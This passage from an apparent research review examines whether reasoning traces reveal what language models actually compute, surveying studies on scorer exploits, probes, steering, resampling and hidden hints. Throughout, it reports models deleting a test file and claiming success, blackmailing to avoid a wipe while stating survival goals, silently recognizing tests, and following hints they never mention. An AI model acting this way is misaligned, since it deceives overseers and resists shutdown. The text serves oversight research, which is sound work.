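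Scoring each branch many times doesn't solve this if the scorer makes the same mistake each time. On route-planning problems with 50 stops, Qian and colleagues averaged 16 ratings per option and kept the top four options. This still discarded the best option at 64.4% of the decision points they classed as conflicts, though the rate across all decision points is probably lower. Their mathematical guarantee covers discarding an option only when the true gap between two options is more than four times the largest possible error in the scorer's average. If that average can be off by 5 points in 100, the gap must exceed 20 points for the guarantee to apply, however many ratings are averaged.

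Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared plain repeated sampling with guided search, in which a scorer chooses which partial solutions to continue. Guided search did better when each method produced one finished solution. When each produced 32, guided search's solve rate on competition problems was about 20 to 30 percentage points lower. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches they analyzed, the scorer had at some step rejected every workable path the program had found. The comparison favors plain sampling because it counted a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions was right, and a user would still need some way to identify the correct one.

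One remedy is to prune less when scores are close. Qian and colleagues' method discards an option only if its score falls below the top score by more than a margin set on earlier tasks. This raised performance by 4.38 points on one search system for agents that use tools. Across five systems, the average improvement was clear only when the search budget was small.

### How far better scorers and shorter searches help

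Supporters of search reply that developers can reduce both the share of candidates that exploit the scorer and the number of candidates in the best-of-n calculation. With 1,000 candidates, the risk would fall from 99% to about 5% if only 1 candidate in 20,000 exploited the scorer. It would fall by the same amount if developers kept the original scorer and stopped at 10 candidates.

Better scorers make a large difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test with 512 school mathematics questions and 32 sampled answers to each. Selecting answers with a perfect checker gave 77.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when the researchers reversed 10% of the checker's verdicts, and to 28.7% when they reversed 30%.

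Adding more checks helps less when they are of the same kind. *Verification Trap* (2026) found that extra tests barely reduced wrong selections when the model writing the tests relied on the same false premise as the code. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

To limit the search, a developer has to know where to stop. Khalaf and colleagues can find the best n, but only after measuring the true quality of a sample of responses. Yano and colleagues avoid this measurement by sorting the scores into two groups and assuming that the group with the higher average is correct. If exploits form the higher group, the method will classify them as correct answers.

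Stopping a search early may reduce performance only slightly on many tasks. After removing the exploits, Oved and colleagues compared evolutionary search with independent sampling, giving each the same number of tokens. Evolutionary search did better by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, and by 23% to 28% in the other three, which were all on one geometry problem. Search is also limited when the model stays fixed, because it can select only from what the model writes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), best-of-n sampling stayed close to the loopholes a model already proposed, while reinforcement learning kept finding new ones.

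Developers can also separate the search from its scorer. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better software to run a coding agent. With a flawed rule for accepting changes, the search ended with a perfect recorded score on its 30 tasks, compared with 46.7 for the original software. The paper's design restores the scoring files after every change and tests security on tasks outside the set the search optimizes.

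These defenses work best against flaws that someone has already thought of. In another task that Oved and colleagues audited, programs planned data transfers across a network, and the scorer took the cost of each link from the program's own plan. Some programs understated the costs, but their plans delivered all the data and produced the same result when the researchers ran them again. Only a comparison with the original network revealed the false costs.

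## Does a written reversal reflect a change inside the model?

Most of the experiments described so far measured reversals by their effect on the answer, which can miss a real change inside the model. A model may shift between two answers internally, write "Wait", and settle on the one it favored first. Another may strongly favor one answer from the start and write "Wait" only as a learned pattern. Both produce the same text and the same answer, so researchers have to examine the model's activations to tell them apart.

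### Finding out what a model would answer

A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations. To train one to predict answers, researchers record activations partway through many traces and pair them with the answer the model eventually gave in each, leaving the model itself unchanged. They can then run the probe at every step of a new trace and track how its prediction changes.

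Researchers can also cut the trace off early and force the model to answer, as Zhao and colleagues did to identify decorative steps. With multiple-choice questions, they measure the probability the model gives each option at that point.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two sets. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. The harder set, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions that tend to need several steps of reasoning.

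A probe that looked at one token at a time predicted R1's final answer to the easier questions only 32% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. If hᵢ is the list of activations at token i and aᵢ is its weight, the probe makes its prediction from the weighted sum

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₜhₜ

where t is the latest token. This raised accuracy to 88%, averaged over all positions in the trace.

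For comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as a text monitor. It read the same part of each trace and output the answer the reasoning seemed to be heading for, or "N/A" if it couldn't identify one.

### Easy questions and hard questions

On the easier questions, probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, well before the text monitor was. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On the harder questions, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually.

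To put a number on the difference, the researchers compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace:

performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose a probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 85% to 95% over a trace, while the monitor's climbs from 15% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.80, so the performativity is 0.70. These are the measured values, with forced answers as a second check:

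| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These values compare how quickly the probe and the monitor improve over a trace. A probe could stay 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, and the performativity would still be zero. R1's 0.012 means the two improved at about the same rate on hard questions. GPT-OSS had a much higher value on the same questions, so its text and activations were less closely matched even when the task was hard.

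The gap on easy questions also depends on the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. It therefore detected when the text showed a preference, which is later than when a well-informed reader could have guessed the answer. A model can also genuinely check an answer and leave it unchanged.

Still, much of this text was unnecessary for answering correctly. The researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On the easier questions, this kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On the harder questions, a threshold of 80% kept the same share of accuracy and saved half the tokens.

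Smaller models seemed to depend more on the text they wrote. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, the probe's accuracy started near chance on the easier questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. This supports the earlier worry from Jia and Mu's results that a trace becomes less informative about a task as models get better at it.

### Confident traces contain reversals too

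Boppana and colleagues argue that R1's written reversals mostly reflect real changes in its beliefs, even if R1 can write a page of reasoning about a question it has already settled. They had Gemini mark three kinds of reversal (backtracks, sudden realizations and reconsiderations). According to their abstract, these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief.

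Their figures support the weaker claim that reversals are less frequent when the probe stays confident throughout a trace. In 215 of R1's 522 traces on the easier questions, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. These traces had 0.020 reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Over 50 steps, that is an average of one reversal, compared with a little over two. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 per step in the confident traces and 0.096 in the others.

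R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that roughly 15% of its reversals came from the confident traces. The other 85% did not all accompany a shift in belief either. The comparison group included every trace in which the probe's confidence was ever below 90%, even if it stayed near 80% throughout.

The timing of reversals is even less consistent. The researchers counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by at least 0.2 between two steps, then looked for reversals in the next ten steps. On the easier questions, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as in stretches without one, but this pattern disappeared on the harder questions. R1's reversals also barely predicted a later shift on either set.

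The results for GPT-OSS are hard to reconcile. In the main text, Boppana and colleagues conclude that this model's reversals tend to come before the shifts. In an appendix, they report that on easier questions it reconsidered in 59% of the stretches after a shift and 35% of the others, while on harder questions it tended to reconsider less often after a shift. These trends varied substantially with the length of the stretch and the size of the shift. They conclude that the timing varies between responses, datasets and models.

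A written reversal sometimes coincides with a change inside the model. In one example, R1 had to work out what a line of code would print in Python 3. It first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and its written answer and the probe's prediction changed together.

Frequent reversals in a response are moderate evidence that the model was unsure, so an overseer could reasonably use them to decide which answers to check first. But difficult questions might cause both the reversals and the uncertainty, so the link between them doesn't show that the reversals resolved anything. A single "Wait" is weak evidence that the model's preferred answer changed at that point.

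A probe's prediction can also stay the same when a written reversal does reflect a change inside the model, because the probe predicts only the final answer. If a model drops a faulty argument for option B and finds a better one, it has really backtracked, but the probe will predict B throughout.

### When the answer forms

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured the timing of internal and written answers more broadly, across nine open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens, a method that needs no training. It feeds activations from an intermediate layer straight into the model's last stage, which turns them into word probabilities. This gives a rough estimate of what the model would write if it skipped the remaining layers.

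The researchers counted a model as committed at a given step if this reading gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. They counted the text as having reached the correct answer once that answer appeared anywhere in it. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

Automatic detectors flagged 168,302 mismatches. In 58.0% of them, the internal reading had stopped changing but the text continued. In an extreme case, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning solved 98.3% of a set of planning problems, but its internal and written answers agreed on only 33% of steps.

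Li and colleagues tested whether the later text mattered by cutting traces off at steps of this kind. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut the same traces at random steps. Part of that advantage may come from position, since a step after the answer has settled is likely to come late, when the model has done more of its reasoning. In another test, they replaced the text of such steps, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 points.

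The measures are fairly crude. A trace that only lists the options already contains the correct answer, so the text may count as having reached that answer too soon. On one set of exam questions, agreement was 89.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 19.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Two models from the same family seem unlikely to reason so differently, so the gap may come from the measurement.

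The results also complicate the contrast between easy and hard tasks. Agreement on GPQA-Diamond was fairly high, at 70% to 81% across all nine models, which fits what Boppana and colleagues found. But agreement was lowest on the planning problems, where written reasoning is very useful. Apparently, a model can need a written trace to solve a task even when the trace doesn't show when the answer formed.

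Li and colleagues found that models often keep writing after their answer has settled, so many written reversals could change nothing. They didn't mark reversals, though, so we can't tell from their study how many of these later steps began with "Wait".

### Making a model backtrack

Probes and the logit lens can show that an internal pattern occurs together with a behavior, but not that it causes the behavior. To test for cause, researchers use steering. They add a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activations while it writes, and see how its behavior changes.

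A common way to find a direction for backtracking is to subtract one average from another:

v = average activations just before a backtrack − average activations overall

Steering then replaces the activations h with h + c × v, where c sets the strength.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. The direction worked best when they took it from a point about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence. So something that contributes to backtracking is present in the model before it writes "Wait".

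They then gave the same traces to the base model, which had no reasoning training, and calculated a direction from its activations. Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as reliably as adding one calculated from the reasoning model's own activations. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. So the base model already represented whatever the direction stands for, and reasoning training seems to have taught the model to backtrack in response to it. This fits the earlier finding that training on rewards builds on what a model can already do.

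The direction did more than make the word "wait" more likely. It seems to represent something more abstract, though Ward and colleagues don't know what. It is also only part of the cause of backtracking, since it was active through much of the model's ordinary text and the model sometimes backtracked without it. They measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so they showed that an internal change can produce the language of backtracking. They didn't test whether the model then reached a different answer.

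Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for more specific causes in the same model. They used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations of two related models into features. Each feature is a direction that tends to be active in a particular kind of text. From 32,768 features, they picked the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. They then steered the model with each one while it tried to find three prime numbers that add up to 100.

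One feature made the model keep returning to its first approach. Others made it bring up loosely related facts, express uncertainty or double-check. Features that lowered the probability of "wait" had more varied effects than those that raised it, many of which just made the model write "wait" over and over.

A further test suggests that making the model reconsider doesn't help it much. The researchers took 100 mathematics problems, of which the model had solved 81, and steered four features one at a time during the first 100 tokens. With three of the features, the model solved between 79% and 84% of the problems, but its responses were typically 21% to 39% longer. The 84% came from a feature that had filled the prime-number trace with "I don't know". The fourth feature reduced accuracy to 61%. But steering adds doubt whether or not the model has made a mistake, so a model may make better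 use of doubts that arise from a real mistake.

Some evidence that deliberation matters for safety comes from a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes transcripts in which an early version did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut these transcripts off just before the harmful action and had the model continue them many times. The model was less likely to take the action when it first deliberated in its trace.

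Steering the model along directions associated with being cautious or analytical led to more written deliberation and fewer destructive actions, while directions associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed had the opposite effect. Steering might have changed the actions directly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the written deliberation. But it does show that the amount of written deliberation can depend on the model's internal state in a way that matters for behavior.

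Anthropic also found a kind of repeated reversal that it calls answer thrashing. In about 0.01% of training transcripts, the model seemed to intend one word, wrote another, noticed the mistake, and then kept repeating it. Across 40 examples, activation patterns linked to stubbornness and outrage rose when the first error appeared, stayed high during the loop, and returned to normal when the model recovered. These reversals had a clear internal counterpart, but the patterns may partly reflect the model's words, because it was also writing about its frustration.

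### Considerations with no written sign

The opposite mismatch, in which a model weighs something internally but writes nothing about it, is more worrying for an overseer. In the study by Li and colleagues, 5.2% of mismatches looked like silent corrections, in which the internal and written answers temporarily disagreed. But the method recorded only whether the answer had appeared in the text, so the model may have announced some of these corrections.

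Anthropic used two main tools to look for considerations that Mythos Preview did not write down. One is a set of features similar to those from a crosscoder. The other is an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary English. Its descriptions can include false details, so Anthropic gives more weight to themes that recur across many tokens.

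One case resembles the earlier example of a coding model that thinks of deleting a failing test. Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, and it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file was different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion.

A monitor with access to the trace could have caught the deletion, because the model discussed it there. The trace never mentioned grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The features only partly supported these descriptions, since they indicated that the model represented its action as breaking a rule, but not that it was thinking about a grader. Anthropic didn't test whether these unwritten considerations affected what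 the model did.

Anthropic measured a related pattern more systematically by checking whether the model recognized that it was in a test. In simulated scenarios that did not mention testing or monitoring, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of this recognition, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the turns that showed signs, the model did not write about it. In about 2,700 turns of internal coding work, only seven showed internal signs of it, and the model did not write about it in any of them.

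An overseer who read only the text of these turns would have concluded that the model took the situation at face value. The text may also not fully show why a model rejects a bad plan. For example, the model may write a good reason for leaving a test file alone while its activations indicate that it also expects someone to check.

The pattern continued in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the models reasoned about evaluation and grading at significant rates, sometimes without putting this reasoning into words.

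A mistake in training makes the figures for Mythos Preview harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for exposing the model's chain of thought to the training signal in around 8% of episodes. This may have taught the model to leave some of what it considers out of its chain of thought, so a model trained without the error might write down more.

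## Do dropped and unstated ideas still shape the answer?

Anthropic's tools suggested that Mythos Preview was considering a grader it never mentioned, but Anthropic did not test whether this changed the model's behavior. Researchers have to add or remove an idea to find out whether it affects the outcome.

An idea that a model writes down and then rejects may also shape the answer, because it stays in the trace, where the model still reads it. If a coding model considers deleting a failing test and decides against it, the idea may have no further effect, or it may return later in the trace in different words. The reason the model gives for its decision may also not be the real cause.

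### Removing an idea until it stays away

A model can write two quite different traces for the same prompt. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace therefore can't show which ideas mattered. They use resampling, which means cutting a trace just before a chosen sentence, having the model write many new continuations from that point, and comparing the outcomes with those of continuations that keep the sentence. They exclude new continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning, because these still contain the idea.

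The importance of a sentence is the difference between the two sets of outcomes:

importance = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in outcome a without the sentence, q(a) is the share that do with it, and the sum covers all outcomes. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If a model blackmails someone in 60% of continuations with a sentence and 50% without it, the sentence's importance is about 0.02. If the sentence makes no difference, its importance is zero.

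A low value may be misleading, because a model can write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure an idea's resilience, which is how often they have to remove it before it stays away:

1. Cut the trace before the sentence and generate a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough to count as the same idea, cut the trace there and generate again.
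4. Stop when no later sentence is close enough, and count the removals.

They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back. But anything the model wrote before the first cut stays in place, so an idea it already stated there can still have an effect.

### A stated motive with little effect

Macar and colleagues applied this to a well-known test of whether models will resort to blackmail. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the new technology chief, is having an affair and will wipe it in seven minutes, at 5 p.m. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe.

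The researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and labeled each sentence's role.

Many traces included statements such as "My primary goal is survival." These were the easiest sentences to get rid of, disappearing after about one to four removals. They also had almost no effect on the outcome, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. In an even choice between two outcomes, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned an action, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, mattered more. By the simpler measure, all types of sentence had seemed about equally important.

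This is evidence that the stated motive did not drive the blackmail, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a cause. The emails about the wipe were still in the prompt, so the model could have responded to the threat without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and note that a model's internal representations may differ from what it writes.

For an overseer, the result makes a written plan a better warning sign than a written motive. It also complicates the earlier suggestion that a model's reason for rejecting a bad plan is worth investigating. If a model writes that it won't delete a test because a reviewer would notice, an overseer could resample without that sentence to see whether the model then deletes the test. But at 100 continuations per sentence, checking every sentence in an 80-sentence trace takes 8,000, so Macar and colleagues see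 the method as a tool for later analysis rather than live monitoring.

### Why handwritten edits mislead

Many experiments on traces, including several described above, alter the model's text or insert text it didn't write. The model may treat the changed text as foreign and discard it, which would make the idea in that text look unimportant.

To measure this problem, Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and chose ones with the intended meaning, so these were sentences the model might have written at that point anyway.

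The borrowed and handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model's immediate reactions differed less. It changed direction after 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of the resampled ones, though it ignored the handwritten ones about twice as often. A handwritten doubt can apparently divert a model briefly without changing what it does in the end.

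Models are also good at recovering when foreign text interrupts their reasoning on math problems. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that nine open models had all solved and disrupted the models' own traces with false facts, wrong steps, random characters or paragraphs from Wikipedia. Most of the models still reached the right answer nearly every time. When a paragraph about slavery interrupted its reasoning on a problem about two-digit numbers, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the problem.

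So a false idea in a trace often does little harm, at least when it is easy to spot and the model can already solve the problem. A model's own rejected ideas may do more harm, because experiments that plant errors, such as Jia and Mu's, may understate how much a model depends on the steps it writes itself.

### How an unmentioned hint works

An idea can also influence a trace without appearing in it. In April 2025, Anthropic published tests in which researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its trace 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When the hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

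Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often invented a justification for the wrong answer. One trace abruptly switched from the right answer to the hinted one without explanation, which an overseer might at least notice.

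The figures for R1 are uncertain. A 2026 retest found that R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, and mentioned them more often when it did. Part of the difference may come from which model judged the traces, since a newer judge found many more mentions than an older one in the same text. But all thirty models in the retest, including recent ones, followed some wrong hints.

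These tests show that models leave hints out, but not how the hints take effect. A model might settle on the hinted answer at once and then justify it in writing, or the hint might bias each step a little. To find out which, Macar and colleagues moved traces from prompts with a hint to prompts without one.

They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces, and asked it each question 100 times with a hint toward a wrong answer and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of that wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the trace's first sentence into a prompt with no hint and had the model continue from it 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

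The more of the trace Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though it could no longer see the hint. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. They call this nudged reasoning. The hint slightly changes which facts the model recalls and how it presents them, and these changes add up.

Each change can be small, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model makes 20 minor choices in a trace and gives answer B if at least 13 favor B. If each choice has a 50% chance of favoring B, the model answers B about 13% of the time. If a hint raises that chance to 60%, the model answers B about 42% of the time. A reader who checked the choices one at a time would probably find nothing wrong with any of them.

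Every copied trace in the experiment had ended in the hinted answer. Such a trace would probably push a model toward that answer even if no hint had been involved, so the gradual rise doesn't measure how much of each step the hint caused. It does show that the written text can bias the answer by itself, which fits Bürger and colleagues' finding that a patient's sex affected diagnoses mostly through the written reasoning.

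### Influence through missing reversals

Across all their traces, Macar and colleagues found that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. A hidden influence may therefore act partly by suppressing backtracking. For example, the hint might lead the model to keep a weak argument for B that it would otherwise have backtracked from.

This would be hard for an overseer to detect, because the sign of trouble is a missing reversal, and nothing in a single trace shows that one is missing. But the word count alone doesn't show that the missing reversals changed any answers. Many reversals change nothing, and the hint may have just made the model more confident.

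Von Recum and colleagues found some evidence that less doubt can lead to worse answers. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in their models' traces expressed doubt. When they had another model paraphrase the trace so far, keeping its content, the share fell to about 7%, and it stayed low as the original model continued. Accuracy then dropped more consistently than after any other kind of edit, including adding false facts. Four of the models also wrote about 60% less.

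Adding doubt had the opposite effect. When the researchers put "Wait" after their edits to traces on logic problems, the models usually recovered slightly more often. The largest gain, about 20 points, came when the edit inserted the start of an unrelated train of thought early in the trace. Together, the two results make it plausible that a model with fewer doubts keeps more of its mistakes, but neither proves that a hint works by removing reversals, because paraphrasing changes more than the amount of doubt.

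### Bias without a planted hint

Hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give their real reasons when nobody is trying to mislead them. It used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that answers "Yes" to both must be wrong on one of them.

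Models sometimes consistently answered "Yes" to both a question and its reverse, or "No" to both, with a plausible argument each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave different release dates for the same film depending on which of the two questions it was answering. Arcuschin and colleagues interpret this as rationalization, in which the model leans toward "Yes" or "No" because of the wording and then finds facts to fit.

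How often it happens depends heavily on the model and the method. An earlier 2025 version of the paper reported it for 5.3% of question pairs with DeepSeek-R1, but acknowledged that many of the flagged pairs were ambiguous. The current version gives 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on, though the rate for one commercial model is 13%. Reasoning models therefore seem to do this rarely on plain factual questions.

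Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. The wording may affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer. The written reasons would then be the real ones, but the wording would have influenced which reasons came up.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The résumés were identical except for the names, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. Models almost never mention race or gender in such traces. Resampling showed which kinds of statement changed the decision. For example, calling a candidate overqualified made rejection more likely.

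Statements that helped or hurt a candidate appeared at different rates for Black women and White men, in the direction of the model's overall bias. On average, whether these statements appeared accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two groups, although the pattern was statistically clear for only five of the eight résumés. The 77.5% figure comes from a regression, which is weaker evidence of cause than resampling.

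In such a case, "overqualified" may be a genuine reason for the decision, and the bias is in how often that reason comes up from one name to another. An overseer can't see this in one candidate's trace and would have to run the same résumé many times under different names and compare the results.

### Answers that ignore the trace's conclusion

A trace can also end with one conclusion while the model gives a different answer. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by changing the ends of traces. They added either a sentence stating a different answer or a plausible argument for one, written by GPT-4o-mini. Six open models then gave a final answer, immediately or after writing an explanation.

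The table shows how often three of the models gave the answer stated at the end of the altered trace, averaged over all versions of the test:

| Model | Graduate-level science | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40.8% | 81.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 29.9% | 49.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 19.5% | 13.4% |

When these models didn't follow the new conclusion, they may have relied on the earlier reasoning or worked out the answer again. Either way, an overseer who read only the last line of the trace would often have mispredicted the model's answer. Skywork-OR1 is a version of the table's R1 model trained further with reinforcement learning, which seems to have made its answers depend less on the stated conclusion.

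The explanation that models write after the trace also affected their answers. On the science questions, four of the six models changed 29% to 33% of their answers when they had to answer at once instead of writing an explanation. A monitor therefore needs to read the explanation as well as the trace.

Xiong and colleagues also inserted a step in the middle of a trace that moved each answer option to the next letter. A model that accepts this step should change its conclusion to match, while one that points out the mistake should keep its original conclusion. On the science questions, QwQ-32B's conclusion matched its response to the step 40% of the time when the step read as ordinary reasoning, and 69% when it read as a reconsideration. Models seem to give text more weight when it looks like a change of mind, which skeptics about written reversals might not expect.

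The text in all of these edits came from outside the model, so it may have been easier to ignore than the model's own words. Ignoring it can also be sensible. If a page of sound reasoning supports B and the last sentence gives C without explanation, B is the better answer.

### Rejected branches that come back

To learn what happens to ideas that a model rejects by itself, researchers can follow them through unedited traces. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) did this for Qwen3-8B on the 24 puzzle, logic-grid puzzles and planning problems. A language model labeled each step of a trace, for example as opening or rejecting a branch. A program then built a tree from the labels and calculated whether each branch could still lead to a solution.

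The model resumed work on a branch it had rejected in 82% of traces on the 24 puzzle and 48% on the logic puzzles. Most of these returns came without any statement that the branch was open again (96.5% on the 24 puzzle and 84.2% on the logic puzzles).

Most of these returns were to branches the model had been right to reject, and the new work on them reached the final answer only about 1% of the time. When the model had rejected a branch by mistake, the new work reached the answer in 2.0% of cases on the 24 puzzle but 33.4% on the logic puzzles. An overseer who ignored every rejected branch would therefore sometimes miss the one that produced the answer.

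More often, the model did not return to a good branch it had wrongly rejected. It returned in about a fifth of cases on the 24 puzzle and the logic puzzles, and in 1.5% on the planning problems. These rejections did not make a wrong answer more likely, apparently because the model usually found another way to the solution. But they were wasteful, because after a rejection the model typically generated more than a third of the trace's tokens before it returned to the branch or the trace ended.

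Some traces contained a complete correct solution that the model failed to use. Among traces that ended in a wrong answer or ran out of room, this happened in 31% on the 24 puzzle, 17% on the logic puzzles and 15% on the planning problems. An overseer who judged a model only by its final answers could therefore underestimate what it can work out, including any harmful knowledge.

These results come from puzzles in which a program can check whether a branch is still viable. No such check exists for a decision like whether to delete a test. The labels contain errors, and the researchers developed them for a single family of models. But the study uses no planted text, so the concern about handwritten edits doesn't apply.

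### What a nudge can and can't do

Defenders of trace monitoring accept that unstated influences exist but argue that they are limited. To favor a sentence because it serves a hidden aim, a model has to recognize the connection silently, in the computation it can do before the next word. It can do this for a simple preference, such as favoring answer B because the professor said B, but by the necessity argument described earlier, it could not silently work out a long plan to deceive its overseers.

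Macar and colleagues similarly expect that in a scenario as complicated as the blackmail test, a model would have to state its goals and conclusions to reason with them. Simple hints usually don't change a model's answer at all. On this view, a hint can bias a choice between available options, but it can't sustain a complex hidden plan.

The argument is reasonable for a single task, but small biases can do a lot of harm when a model makes many decisions. If a hidden preference changes 3% of hiring decisions, it affects 300 of every 10,000 candidates, without the model having to plan anything. The limit on silent influence also weakens as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, since they can presumably recognize less obvious ways to serve a hidden aim.

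## Can an overseer see the branches a search agent dropped?

An idea that a model rejects in its own trace stays in the text, where an overseer can find it. In a tree-search agent, a dropped branch may exist only in model calls that don't contribute to the final output. An overseer can read that branch later only if the search program saves it.

Suppose such a program directs a model to repair code that fails a test. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe the cycle of Monte Carlo tree search, a common method:

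1. Selection: the program picks a saved state to work from, such as the original code or a half-finished repair.
2. Expansion: the model proposes next actions, such as correcting the date parser, changing the time zone setting or deleting the test.
3. Simulation: the program continues from a new state to see how well it turns out, and a scorer rates the result.
4. Backpropagation: the program uses the score to update its averages for every earlier state on that branch, and then returns to selection.

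In selection, the program has to weigh branches that have scored well against branches it has hardly tried. A standard rule picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the action's average score so far, n is how often the program has tried it, N is how often the program has visited the current state, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Say the program has visited the original code ten times. It tried the date parser seven times, with an average score of 0.6, and the time zone setting three times, with an average of 0.5. If c is 0.5, the totals are 0.89 and 0.94, so the program tries the time zone setting next. A branch with a poor score can come back in this way, and an overseer can't be sure which branches the program has dropped until the search ends.

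An agent's actions produce responses from tools and websites. Qian and colleagues write the new state as z′ = T(z, a, o), where z is the old state, a is the action and o is the response. A record of the model's words leaves out o, so an overseer also needs the responses to know what happened on a branch.

### How much lies outside the chosen path

With three options at each of four steps, a full tree has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 nodes, not counting the starting state. An overseer who reads only the chosen path sees four of them and misses the other 116, or 97% of the tree. Most programs prune as they go, but the path is still a small part of what they generate. A program that keeps the best two states after each step generates 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 21 nodes, and 17 of them are off the path.

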